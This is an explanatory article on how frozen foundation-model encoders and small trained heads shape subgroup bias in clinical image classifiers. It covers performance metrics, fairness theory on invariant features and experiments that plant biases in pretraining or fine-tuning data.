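# How frozen foundation-model features affect bias in clinical classifiers

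## How a fixed encoder and a trained head make a clinical classifier

Foundation models are large neural networks that developers train once on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. In medicine, there are such models for chest X-rays, tissue slides, brain scans and recordings of coughs. A team that wants a pneumonia detector often uses one of these networks to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, then trains a much smaller classifier on those lists. The large network is called the encoder, and the small classifier is called the head. The encoder is frozen, which means its weights do not change while the team trains the head.

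The encoder's list of numbers can often reveal a patient's sex, age or race as well as signs of disease. Researchers worry that this will make the head work less well for some groups of patients than for others.

### From X-ray to probability

The encoder *f* turns an image *x* into an embedding *h* = *f*(*x*), and the head *g* turns the embedding into a probability of disease, *p* = *g*(*h*). Training on the clinical labels changes only *g*.

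*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) introduced RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder with 87 million weights that will serve as the running example. Its developers started with a network for everyday images and trained it further on 838,000 X-rays, without using diagnoses or radiologists' reports. One copy of the network received crops of an image, or the image with parts masked out, and was trained to predict what a second copy computed from a fuller view of the same image.

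The encoder takes an X-ray as a 518-by-518-pixel image and cuts it into 1,369 small patches. It adds one more slot, the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image as the data pass through the layers. At the last layer, the CLS token holds 768 numbers, which form the embedding. The individual numbers need not have clinical meanings of their own, since a disease can show up as a pattern across many of them.

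The simplest head multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The head has 769 adjustable numbers, compared with 87 million in the encoder. Training compares *p* with the label *y* (1 for disease, 0 for none) and lowers the cross-entropy loss, −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*). For a single patient, the correction to *w* is proportional to (*y* − *p*)*h*, which moves the weights towards the patient's embedding if the patient has the disease and away from it if not. Fine-tuning the whole system would also adjust the encoder *f*, but when the encoder is frozen, only the head changes. If two patients have the same embedding, training the head cannot give them different probabilities, even if a radiologist could see differences between their X-rays.

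### Why developers leave the encoder alone

The most common argument for freezing the encoder is that labelled cases are scarce. *Health AI Developer Foundations* (Kiraly, Baur and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of encoders from Google, including CXR Foundation for chest X-rays. Tuberculosis classifiers trained on its embeddings of 45 images were non-inferior to radiologists on an external dataset. A network with millions of trainable weights can easily memorise 45 images, while a small head has less capacity to do so. *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares frozen and fully fine-tuned encoders at distinguishing people with mild cognitive impairment from people without it. Performance was scored by AUROC, a measure of ranking (explained below) on which 0.5 is chance. With a tenth of the labels, the frozen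 encoder reached 0.652 and the fine-tuned one 0.579. With all the labels, the two did not differ significantly. The frozen encoder was worse at estimating a person's age from the scan, with an average error of 5.54 years compared with 3.29 for the fine-tuned one.

Training a head also takes little computation. Li, Merkow and colleagues (2025), in *From Embeddings to Accuracy*, trained heads on embeddings of 8,842 radiographs, using an ordinary processor. Logistic regression and a small neural network took between five and six seconds, and the slowest method took 42 seconds. Running the encoder takes the most computation, but it happens only once per image. A developer can then use the same stored embedding for any number of classifiers, according to Google's *CXR Foundation Model* documentation.

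A more theoretical worry is that fine-tuning may overwrite useful features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a simplified two-layer linear network and found that fine-tuning changes the encoder only along directions that occur in the training inputs. The features of familiar inputs therefore change while those of unfamiliar inputs hardly do, and the head, now fitted to the changed features, makes errors on unfamiliar inputs. On ten image benchmarks, none of them medical, fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate than a frozen encoder on familiar data and 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar data. The effect requires good pretrained features and a large change in the data. Training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network partly prevents it, and on the same benchmarks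 this beat both ordinary fine-tuning and a frozen encoder.

Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking of frozen, partly updated and fully updated encoders. In one study of brain-tumour slides, frozen and fully updated encoders did about equally well on local data, but the frozen encoder did better on an external cohort. In a study of CT scans, full fine-tuning did better with all the labels, but its performance fell faster as the number of labels was reduced. Fine-tuning therefore risks overwriting pretrained features but does not always do so, and developers can test for it.

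Sometimes the encoder has to stay frozen because its weights are not available. When Glocker, Jones and colleagues carried out the first audit of a frozen chest X-ray encoder (*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, 2023), Google offered CXR Foundation only through a programming interface that took images and returned features, so nobody outside the company could alter the weights. By November 2024, according to Kiraly and colleagues, Google had released the weights of its X-ray, pathology and skin encoders, but those for CT and audio remained behind an interface, partly because the terms of some datasets forbid sharing models trained on them. A hospital that uses an encoder through an interface can examine the embeddings and change the head, but it cannot repair the encoder.

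### Kinds of head

Heads differ in how much of the encoder's output they use and how flexibly they can combine it. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built three heads on top of frozen RAD-DINO, each predicting eight findings at once.

The linear head described above needs 769 numbers for each finding, or 6,152 for eight findings. It can weigh features against each other, but it cannot express a rule such as "this feature counts only when that one is high".

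A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes the embedding through a hidden layer, which combines the 768 numbers and applies a non-linear function to the results before the final weighting. The version in this study had 598,280 parameters.

Attention pooling also uses the patch tokens. Gupta and colleagues take the CLS token and all patch tokens from four layers of the encoder and join the layers end to end, so each position in the image has 4 × 768 numbers. For each finding, the head learns a query, a vector that it compares with every position to set that position's weight. The weighted average then goes to a linear classifier. A query for pneumothorax (air between the lung and chest wall) could in principle give more weight to the edge of the lung, which the CLS token alone may describe poorly. The encoder is still frozen, but the head is hardly small, with 37.8 million parameters, more than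 two fifths as many as the encoder.

A digitised tissue slide is far too large to enter an encoder whole, so pathology needs a further step. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) follow the usual procedure. They cut each slide into patches of 512 by 512 pixels and embed each patch separately with a frozen encoder. A trainable aggregator then pools the patch embeddings into one embedding for the slide, from which an MLP predicts the diagnosis. The pathologist has to label only the slide, not the patches, so the aggregator must learn which patches matter. The aggregator and the MLP together make up the head.

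### Measuring performance, and measuring it by group

The head outputs a probability, but a clinic needs a decision, so someone has to set a threshold above which the system flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags. Youden's J is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags patients with and without the disease at the same rate.

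All three depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank patients no better than chance, and 1.0 means every sick patient scores higher than every healthy one. AUROC does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of disease. If a head is well calibrated, about 25% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 25% have the disease.

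The following counts are invented. Two groups each contain 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it, and the head gives every patient one of five scores.

| Score | Group A, disease | Group A, no disease | Group B, disease | Group B, no disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 25 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.11 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 40 |

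Group B's scores follow the same pattern as group A's, shifted one step lower. Each group has 10,000 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient scores higher in 7,550 of these pairs and the two tie in 1,600, so both groups have an AUROC of 0.835 and there is no disparity by that measure.

At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags 85 of the 100 sick patients and 30 of the 100 healthy ones in group A, compared with 60 and 10 in group B. Sensitivity differs by 25 percentage points, but Youden's J is similar, at 0.55 and 0.50, because group B's fewer false alarms offset most of its additional missed cases. The false-positive rate over all patients is 20%, which matches the operating point at which Glocker and colleagues compared groups. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a review of models that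 predict lung problems around surgery, warns more generally that AUROC does not convey performance at the thresholds clinicians use.

The head's scores are well calibrated for group A but too low for group B. In group A, 25 of the 45 patients who received a score of 0.56 are ill, so the score is about right. In group B, 60 of the 70 patients with that score are ill, so the head underestimates their risk. Using a threshold of 0.2 for group B alone would give both groups identical rates, because their two curves coincide. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) raises three objections to this remedy: real curves may never meet, combining sex, age and race multiplies the number of thresholds, and small groups yield poor estimates.

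The same researchers made the underdiagnosis rate a central measure for chest X-rays. It is the share of patients with disease whom the classifier labels healthy. For a single disease, it equals one minus sensitivity, so it is 15% in group A and 40% in group B. For a system that looks for many diseases, they compute it as the share of ill patients who wrongly receive the label "no finding". They single out this error because of its effect on triage. A patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician who may notice the mistake, whereas a patient labeled healthy goes to the back of the queue.

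Which group a classifier appears to disadvantage can depend on the measure. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that women and younger patients mostly had higher underdiagnosis rates. Yet when the classifier called someone healthy, it was wrong less often for women than for men and less often for younger patients than for older ones. The cause is the base rate, the share of a group that has the condition. If few people in a group are ill, few of those called healthy can be ill. All these measures also depend on the accuracy of the labels. In the large X-ray collections, software extracts the labels from radiologists' reports, so if doctors overlook disease more often in one group, the missed cases are labelled healthy and the classifier is scored as correct when it misses them too.

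### Encoding, reliance and disparity

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) prompted much of the interest in what patient information embeddings contain with *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which clinicians generally cannot do, and obtained AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on external datasets. Predictions from body-mass index alone reached only 0.55, and those from recorded diagnoses at most 0.61, so neither explains the result. The finding may not extend to every kind of image. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports weaker predictions of race, which transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

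Unlike those networks, which were trained to recognise race, a frozen encoder is not trained to predict such an attribute. To test whether its embedding encodes the attribute anyway, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the embedding. The probe's performance measures how well the attribute is encoded. Pérez-García and colleagues trained a linear probe on RAD-DINO's embeddings of X-rays without findings, and it identified the patient's sex with 99.6% accuracy. They consider this a strength of the encoder, since radiologists also take sex and age into account when they interpret an image.

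Reliance is how much the clinical head's disease predictions depend on the attribute's signal. It is a property of the head, not the probe. If the head is linear with weights *w*, moving an embedding a distance δ along the direction *u* that separates men from women changes the score by δ(*w*·*u*), measured before the score is converted to a probability.

Subgroup disparity is a difference between groups in one of the performance measures, such as the 25-point gap in sensitivity in the table. One can measure it without examining the system's internals.

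A common assumption is that encoding an attribute leads to reliance on it, and that reliance leads to disparity. Suppose most of the pneumonia cases in a hospital's training records come from a men's ward. The embedding encodes the patient's sex, so the head can lower its training loss by slightly raising every man's score and slightly lowering every woman's. Sex has become a shortcut, a signal that correlates with the diagnosis in the training data without being evidence of the disease. A woman with pneumonia now scores lower than a man with equally diseased lungs, so more of the women with pneumonia fall below the threshold.

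Gupta and colleagues described this chain as the risk that motivates work on the subject. Gichoya and colleagues went further, writing that models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different outcomes for different groups, although they acknowledged that their own experiments had established no new disparity. Glocker and colleagues were more guarded, holding that bias in the features is not necessarily a problem, and they measured disease detection in each group.

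## What theory says a head can and cannot correct

A classifier on a frozen encoder can work worse for one group for two reasons. The embedding may reveal which group a patient belongs to, and the head may use this in its predictions. Or the embedding may contain less information about the disease for that group than for another. A developer can retrain the head to ignore the group, but retraining it can't recover information that the encoder has discarded. A real system can have both problems.

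### A head that uses group information

In a hypothetical example, an encoder's embedding holds only two numbers: a disease score *s*, and a marker that is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. In both groups, the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 0 in healthy patients and 2 in sick ones. The groups are the same size, but 40% of patients in group A have the disease, compared with 20% in group B.

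Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction. If π is the base rate in the patient's group, then

log-odds of disease = 2*s* − 2 + log(π/(1 − π)).

The part 2*s* − 2 measures how strongly the score points to disease, and it is the same for everyone with that score. The last term is −0.41 in group A and −1.39 in group B. A patient in group A therefore gets log-odds 0.98 higher than a patient in group B with the same score. A linear head can produce these log-odds exactly, with a weight of 2 on the score and 0.98 on the marker.

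At a probability cut-off of 0.5, the head flags patients in group A with scores above 1.20 and patients in group B with scores above 1.69. Sensitivity is 79% in group A and 62% in group B, so the underdiagnosis rates are 21% and 38%. The false-positive rates are 11.5% in group A and 4.5% in group B.

This head's probabilities are correct in both groups, and no other rule based on this embedding makes fewer mistakes overall. The disparity arises because a patient from a group in which the disease is rarer needs stronger evidence in the image to reach the same probability. AUROC is 0.92 in both groups, so it does not show the disparity, just as it did not for the invented counts in the previous section.

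Once the marker is deleted, the best head can use only the overall base rate of 30%, which puts the cut-off at a score of 1.42 for everyone. Both groups then have a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 7.7%. Per 1,000 patients in each group, the system misses about 19 fewer sick patients in group B and 28 more in group A than it did with the marker. The overall error rate rises from 13.3% to 13.9%.

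The probabilities also become wrong. When this head predicts a 50% chance of disease, the true chance is 61% in group A and 37% in group B. That may not matter to a clinic that acts only on the flag, but it would mislead a doctor who weighs the predicted risk against the risks of treatment.

### An embedding with less signal for one group

In a second example, the base rates are equal and there is no marker, but the mean score of sick patients is 2 in group A and only 1 in group B. Healthy patients still have a mean of 0, and the standard deviation is still 1. The AUROC is 0.92 in group A and 0.76 in group B. If the clinic accepts a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, sensitivity is 76% in group A and 39% in group B. Lowering the cut-off for group B until its sensitivity also reaches 76% raises its false-positive rate to 39%.

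A head cannot separate sick from healthy patients in group B any better than the frozen features allow. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) describes a classifier as a chain in which the input determines the features and the features determine the prediction. The head is the processing step here, and the two distributions are the embeddings of sick patients in group B and the embeddings of healthy patients in group B.

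One measure of how far apart two distributions lie is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the event is "the head flags this patient", the difference between the sick and the healthy is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is Youden's J. For any head, therefore,

*J* in group B ≤ total variation distance between the embeddings of sick and healthy patients in group B.

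In the example, the limit is 0.68 for group A and 0.38 for group B. A larger head, more training data or a different loss function might bring a poor classifier up to the limit, but not past it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma extends this limit to the whole ROC curve. Since a higher score always means a higher chance of disease in this example, 0.76 is the highest AUROC that any head can reach in group B.

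Removing group information from the embedding is also a processing step, so it cannot raise the limit either. Telling the head which group a patient is in would not help, because that value is the same for everyone in group B and so cannot separate the sick from the healthy.

The limit depends on which encoder output the head receives, so it may be higher for an attention-pooling head than for one that receives only the CLS token. A head may also fall short of its limit because it is too simple or was trained on too few patients from one group. A low AUROC in one group therefore does not prove that the encoder lost the signal.

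An image may contain less information about a disease in one group than in another. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, note that a diagnosis can be harder in one group for physiological or technical reasons, such as the amount of breast or fat tissue that obscures a recording. An encoder only processes the image, so it cannot recover what the image does not show. Fine-tuning or a different encoder can help only if the image contains disease information that the current embedding lacks. This is plausible for small lesions, because *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small heads on frozen chest X-ray embeddings, cautions that such embeddings can discard their signal. If a disease appears as small lesions more often in one group, the embedding would lose more disease information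 for that group.

### Which group differences reach the prediction

In a real embedding of 768 numbers, two groups may differ in a great many ways, and most of them need not affect a particular diagnosis. For a linear head, one can calculate the average effect exactly. Let μ(A, *y*) be the average embedding of patients in group A with diagnosis *y*, and μ(B, *y*) the same for group B. The head computes the log-odds, also called the logit, as *w*·*h* + *b*. The average logit in group A is therefore *w*·μ(A, *y*) + *b*, and the constant *b* cancels when one subtracts the average for group B:

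mean logit gap = *w*·(μ(A, *y*) − μ(B, *y*)).

*FairSSL* (Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to analyse linear classifiers on learned features, across all patients and within one diagnosis. The gap depends on the angle between the head's weights and the difference in group means, and it is zero when the two are perpendicular, however far apart the group means are.

In the first example, the average embeddings of sick patients in the two groups differ only in the marker, by 1, and the head gives the marker a weight of 0.98, so the gap is 0.98. If the marker were 10 instead of 1 in group A, the groups would be ten times as far apart, but the best head would use a weight of 0.098 and the gap would be the same. If the base rates were equal, the best weight would be zero and the gap would vanish, even though a probe could still identify every patient's group. Real embeddings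 can come close to this last case. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, predicted sex from frozen embeddings with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing the linear trace of sex lowered the AUROC for clinical findings by less than 0.001 on average.

Comparisons between groups should use patients with the same diagnosis. In the first example, the groups' average logits differ by 1.78 across all patients, but 0.80 of that difference exists only because more people in group A are ill.

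The formula also applies to the second example, where the encoder keeps less signal for group B. The average score of sick patients is 2 in group A and 1 in group B, so the logit gap among the sick equals the head's weight on the disease score. There is no gap among healthy patients. The groups differ along the direction the head needs for the diagnosis, so deleting that direction would delete the disease signal. A logit gap therefore shows that a group difference reaches the prediction, but not that removing it is safe.

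Equal averages do not guarantee equal results either. Cheong and colleagues prove a bound that, for the sigmoid function in the head, becomes

difference in mean predicted probability ≤ ¼ (|mean logit gap| + spread in A + spread in B),

where the spread is the average distance of a patient's logit from the group mean. The spreads remain even when the gap is zero, since two groups can have the same average and differently shaped distributions. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, saw this in Dutch census data, where the task was to predict whether someone had a high-level occupation. They retrained the head with a penalty that made the mean scores of men and women equal among people with the same true outcome. The means matched almost perfectly, but the gap in error rates between the sexes was 0.08, compared with 0.055 before.

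*FairSplit* (2026) instead bounds the average logit gap by the head's largest weight multiplied by a measure of statistical dependence between features and group. The bound loosens as embeddings get longer and groups get rarer, so it may be too loose to be useful for a small group when the embedding is long. The simple formula no longer holds for an MLP head, because the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others. An MLP head may therefore respond to group differences that leave the average embedding unchanged.

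### Features that do not reveal the group

If group information in the embedding allows the head to treat groups differently, it seems natural to require an embedding without it. Petersen and colleagues distinguished two versions of this requirement and asked what it would guarantee.

Marginal invariance means that the embeddings *h* have the same distribution in both groups, *P*(*h* | A) = *P*(*h* | B). No probe can then identify the group from *h* better than chance. Because *h* is the head's only input, its predictions also have the same distribution in both groups. With a common cut-off, the head flags the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity.

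Class-conditional invariance requires *h* to have the same distribution in both groups only among patients with the same diagnosis, *P*(*h* | A, *y*) = *P*(*h* | B, *y*). By the same reasoning, the predictions then have the same distribution in both groups among sick patients and among healthy patients, so both groups have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. This is called equalised odds.

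In the first example, the disease score without the marker is class-conditionally invariant but not marginally invariant. Illness is more common in group A, so high scores are too, and a probe could predict the group from the score with an AUROC of 0.58. The score therefore encodes the group in the technical sense, even though it contains only evidence of disease. Petersen and colleagues add that the effect grows with the number of labels. If a system correctly predicts many diseases whose base rates differ between groups, its predictions alone may identify the group.

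Replacing the score with the patient's rank within their own group would make it marginally invariant. The best head would then flag the top 26% of each group. The table compares this version with the other two versions of the first example, all at a probability cut-off of 0.5.

| What the head receives | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | False positives, A | False positives, B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
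| Score and group marker | 79% | 62% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Score only | 72% | 72% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| Rank within own group | 60% | 80% | 4.0% | 12.7% | 16.3% |

Removing all group information reversed the disparity and made it slightly larger. It also treats similar patients differently. The head flags a patient with a disease score of 1.4 in group B but not in group A, because that score ranks higher within group B. The head applies the same rule to everyone, so the unequal treatment now comes from the features.

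Better features would not remove the problem. Zhao and Gordon proved that under demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's error rate is at least the difference between the share of patients the system flags and the share who are ill, and demographic parity makes the flagged share the same in both groups. If 40% of one group and 20% of the other are ill, the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one of them is 10% or more, even if the images separate sick from healthy patients perfectly. Petersen and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a classifier that flagged equal shares of men and women would be undesirable.

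### Why invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient

Petersen and colleagues conclude that invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness in medical imaging. The first example supports the claim that they are not necessary, at least if fairness means equal error rates. The head can keep the group marker and its correct probabilities while the clinic flags patients with a probability above 61% in group A and above 37% in group B. Both cut-offs correspond to a disease score of 1.42, so the two groups have equal error rates. This requires the clinic to know each patient's group and be willing to use it. Where that is acceptable, adjusting the output this way is provably optimal, according to the review *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024).

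The second example shows most clearly why invariance is not sufficient. A developer could add random noise with a variance of 3 to every score in group A and then halve the result. Group A's scores would then have a mean of 1 for the sick and 0 for the healthy, with a standard deviation of 1, as in group B. With equal base rates, this satisfies both kinds of invariance. The AUROC is now 0.76 in both groups, so group A has lost accuracy and group B has gained none, which researchers call levelling down. A more sophisticated method could not avoid this, because group B's AUROC cannot rise above 0.76 and identical distributions give both groups the same AUROC.

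Class-conditional invariance also generally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, as the example of the deleted marker showed. Another drawback is that it ignores differences among patients with the same label. If the sick patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, their features can match those of the other group only if patients with different severity receive the same embedding. A radiologist would want to see that difference, and a head for another task might need it.

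Whether an encoder is invariant also depends on the dataset. Parikh and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance still holds when base rates change, as long as the images of sick and healthy patients in each group look the same as before. Marginal invariance generally does not, because it depends on the mix of sick and healthy patients. An encoder adjusted to be marginally invariant at one hospital may therefore lose that property at another where only the base rates differ.

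The same researchers tested the argument on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, using networks trained for the diagnosis rather than frozen foundation models. They removed half the positive images of women, so that about 21% of women's test images and 31% of men's showed oedema (fluid in the lungs). Without alignment, the gap in error rates between the sexes was 0.10. Moderate pressure towards marginal invariance reduced it to 0.02, but the strongest pressure raised it again to 0.05. This fits a disparity that closes and then reverses, as in the table, although the published gaps do not show which sex was worse off. At the strongest setting, predicted risk was on average 7 percentage points too high for women and 3 points too low for men. Class-conditional alignment left an error gap of only 0.02, but it also distorted the risks, by 5 and 2 points. A probe could still recover sex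 to some extent in all cases, so these experiments test only approximate invariance.

### When invariance can help

All of this assumes that the difference in base rates is real. Suppose instead that it comes from how a hospital collected its training data, and that in the clinic 30% of each group has the disease. The head with the group marker still has sensitivities of 79% and 62%, but its probabilities are now wrong, and its overall error rate is 14.5%. The head without the marker has equal sensitivities, correct probabilities and an error rate of 13.9%. The men's ward in the previous section is an example.

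Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove this contrast as a theorem in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They call invariance effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if the features lose nothing useful for prediction on the test data. Invariance cannot be both when the training and test data have the same distribution. If group information helps to predict the diagnosis in the training data, it also helps in the test data, and if it does not help, an ideally trained model would not encode it. Invariance can therefore help only if the association between group and diagnosis changes between training and test, and even then it may not. In their experiments with deliberately biased training images, it helped mainly when one group's images had been altered and the group was easy to recognise.

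One assumption in that proof fits frozen encoders poorly. A foundation model is not trained for the clinical task at hand, so its embedding can contain a patient's sex whether or not sex helps with the diagnosis. An ideal head would ignore this information when it doesn't help. A head trained on a few dozen patients may instead learn a chance association between sex and disease, and removing sex from the features could then help even if the population stays the same. Parikh and colleagues also concede that reducing excess group information may have a regularising effect, which would make the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

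Another argument for invariance is that one encoder may serve many heads, including some by developers who never check for bias. Correcting the features once would be easier than correcting every classifier. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) offers some support. It trained features with a fairness penalty, froze them, and replaced the head with a new one trained without any penalty. On three non-medical tasks, the new head kept between 92% and 98% of the reduction in the sensitivity gap.

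However, the new heads were for the same tasks as the old ones, and class-conditional invariance is relative to a particular label. Features that match between men and women with pneumonia may not match between men and women with an enlarged heart. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves more generally that no fixed representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier built on it across all possible populations. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) adds that methods that try to make every later classifier fair typically lose more accuracy than methods that correct a single classifier.

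Zhao and Gordon also prove that if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar, invariant features help bring their overall error rates close together. Petersen and colleagues see a use for invariance when labels are missing for a new population, so nobody can train or check a head on it directly. Both conditions can occur in medicine, but a developer with labelled patients from every group can measure the error rates instead of relying on the features to equalise them.

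Parikh and colleagues recommend reducing group information to the lowest level that still allows accurate, robust and fair prediction, instead of aiming for none. A developer cannot find that level with a probe alone. In the first example, a probe can predict group from the disease score alone with an AUROC of 0.58, so lowering that figure to 0.50 would require distorting the evidence of disease.

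## Experiments in which the bias was planted

If an audit shows that a finished classifier misses more disease in women than in men, the encoder is only one possible cause. The women in the test data may have had milder disease or less accurate labels, or the head may have been trained on fewer women. An experiment can change one of these factors while holding the rest fixed, which an audit cannot do. For example, researchers can train two classifiers in runs that differ only in whether most of the cancer slides come from one hospital, then test both on the same slides. Any difference in results beyond chance variation between runs must come from the link between hospital and cancer in the training data.

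Researchers can plant such a link in the encoder's pretraining data to test whether a bias in the encoder survives when the head learns from clean data. They can also plant it in the head's training data to test whether the head will use information that the encoder happens to supply.

### A yellow square in the pretraining data

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted a bias in ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, 118 of them dogs. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures without changing the labels, then trained one encoder on the altered collection and another on the original. They adapted both encoders to new tasks, such as recognising flowers or aircraft, using training images without the square. They then measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified test image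 made the classifier get it wrong. Because the square can cause errors just by hiding part of an image, they used the encoder trained on the original collection as the baseline.

When the encoder was frozen and only a new last layer was trained, the square caused more errors with the marked encoder than with the clean one on every task. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not eliminate it, although other network designs were less affected. Putting the square on more dog pictures made the original ImageNet classifier more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the adapted classifiers.

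The researchers then tried to remove the bias by balancing the new training data, adding the square at random to images of every class so that it no longer indicated the class. Full fine-tuning on these data removed the bias, but a new head trained on frozen features was still partly sensitive to the square. Even this encoder was not completely frozen, because the averages it uses to rescale its internal signals adapted to the new images while its weights stayed fixed.

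### Why a clean head can inherit the bias

Salman and colleagues motivate their experiments with a linear classifier that takes the image *x* itself as input. A developer fits its weights *w* to the original data, then continues training them on new data. As with the linear head described earlier, each training example changes *w* by a multiple of its input, which here is the image. However long training continues, the total change in *w* is therefore a weighted sum of the new images. If there are fewer new images than input dimensions, some directions are orthogonal to all of them, and *w* never changes along those directions. For example, if one corner is black in every new image, training will not change a large weight on a yellow square in that corner.

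This argument applies to a linear model that keeps its old weights, so it does not explain the result for frozen features. In that experiment, the new head started from random weights and had no earlier dependence on the square to preserve. It also probably had few unused directions, because the encoder's embedding has 512 numbers and even the smallest new training set had 2,040 images.

The bias must therefore reach the head through the encoder. If adding the square moves an embedding by δ, the output of a linear head with weights *w*, trained on clean images, will change whenever *w*·δ is not zero, meaning that δ lies partly along directions the head uses for its task. Training on balanced data favors a small *w*·δ, but this may be impossible to achieve if δ varies from image to image or overlaps with the signal needed for the task. Full fine-tuning can change δ itself.

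### Age and gender in portraits

The researchers also planted a more natural bias, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They trained one encoder to tell young faces from old ones on 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 old men, and a comparison encoder on 2,500 of each. They then gave both encoders a new head for the same task, trained on 10,000 other portraits in which age and gender were unrelated. They tried three versions of the head's training set, with no men, one fifth men and one half men.

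In all three cases, the classifier with the biased encoder depended more on gender than the one with the comparison encoder. For example, after training on women alone, it was still more likely to call a man old. Full fine-tuning did not remove the bias here, unlike in the experiment with the yellow square. Retraining the encoder on balanced data can therefore correct the bias, but it does not always do so.

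These encoders had learned the same task as the new head from labels, and their training favored treating signs of being male as signs of age. RAD-DINO, the chest X-ray encoder described earlier, learned without diagnoses, so its training did not directly favor mixing sex with disease. The CelebA result is evidence that balancing the head's data can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen with a medical encoder.

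### Attempts to overwrite the bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained one encoder to distinguish men from women and others to recognise features such as hats, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 portraits for eleven other attributes. The encoder trained on gender produced a larger gap in false-positive rates between women and men than the others did for only four of the eleven attributes, including blond hair and bags under the eyes. The bias carried over more readily when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender or harder to detect than gender. It also faded with more fine-tuning images, and the choice of encoder stopped mattering after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

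They then tested whether different training data could correct the bias, using MoCo, a widely available encoder. In the test data, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. When the training data had the same proportion, the false-positive rate was 46 percentage points lower for women than for men. Raising the proportion to 30% in training reduced the gap to 27 points and left the AUROC at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUROC was 0.85. Reweighting existing images also helped, but less.

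Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer, and they suggest that freezing explains why Salman and colleagues found a more persistent bias. The yellow-square experiment supports this, since balancing also worked there once the whole network could change. A bias may still be correctable when the encoder is frozen. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who had 130,216 portraits and found that retraining only the last layer helped to overcome spurious correlations. A clinical team that freezes its encoder because it has only a few dozen labelled images has much less data for correcting a bias this way.

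More recently, in *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) studied ten encoders with naturally occurring biases. All were of the CLIP type, which learns from images and their captions, and they were similarly accurate but differed in social bias. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a small network to connect it to a frozen language model, which then answered questions about images and wrote captions. Across 28 comparisons, they found no consistent relation between an encoder's bias and the finished system's bias. The strongest correlation was 0.61 (*p* = 0.06).

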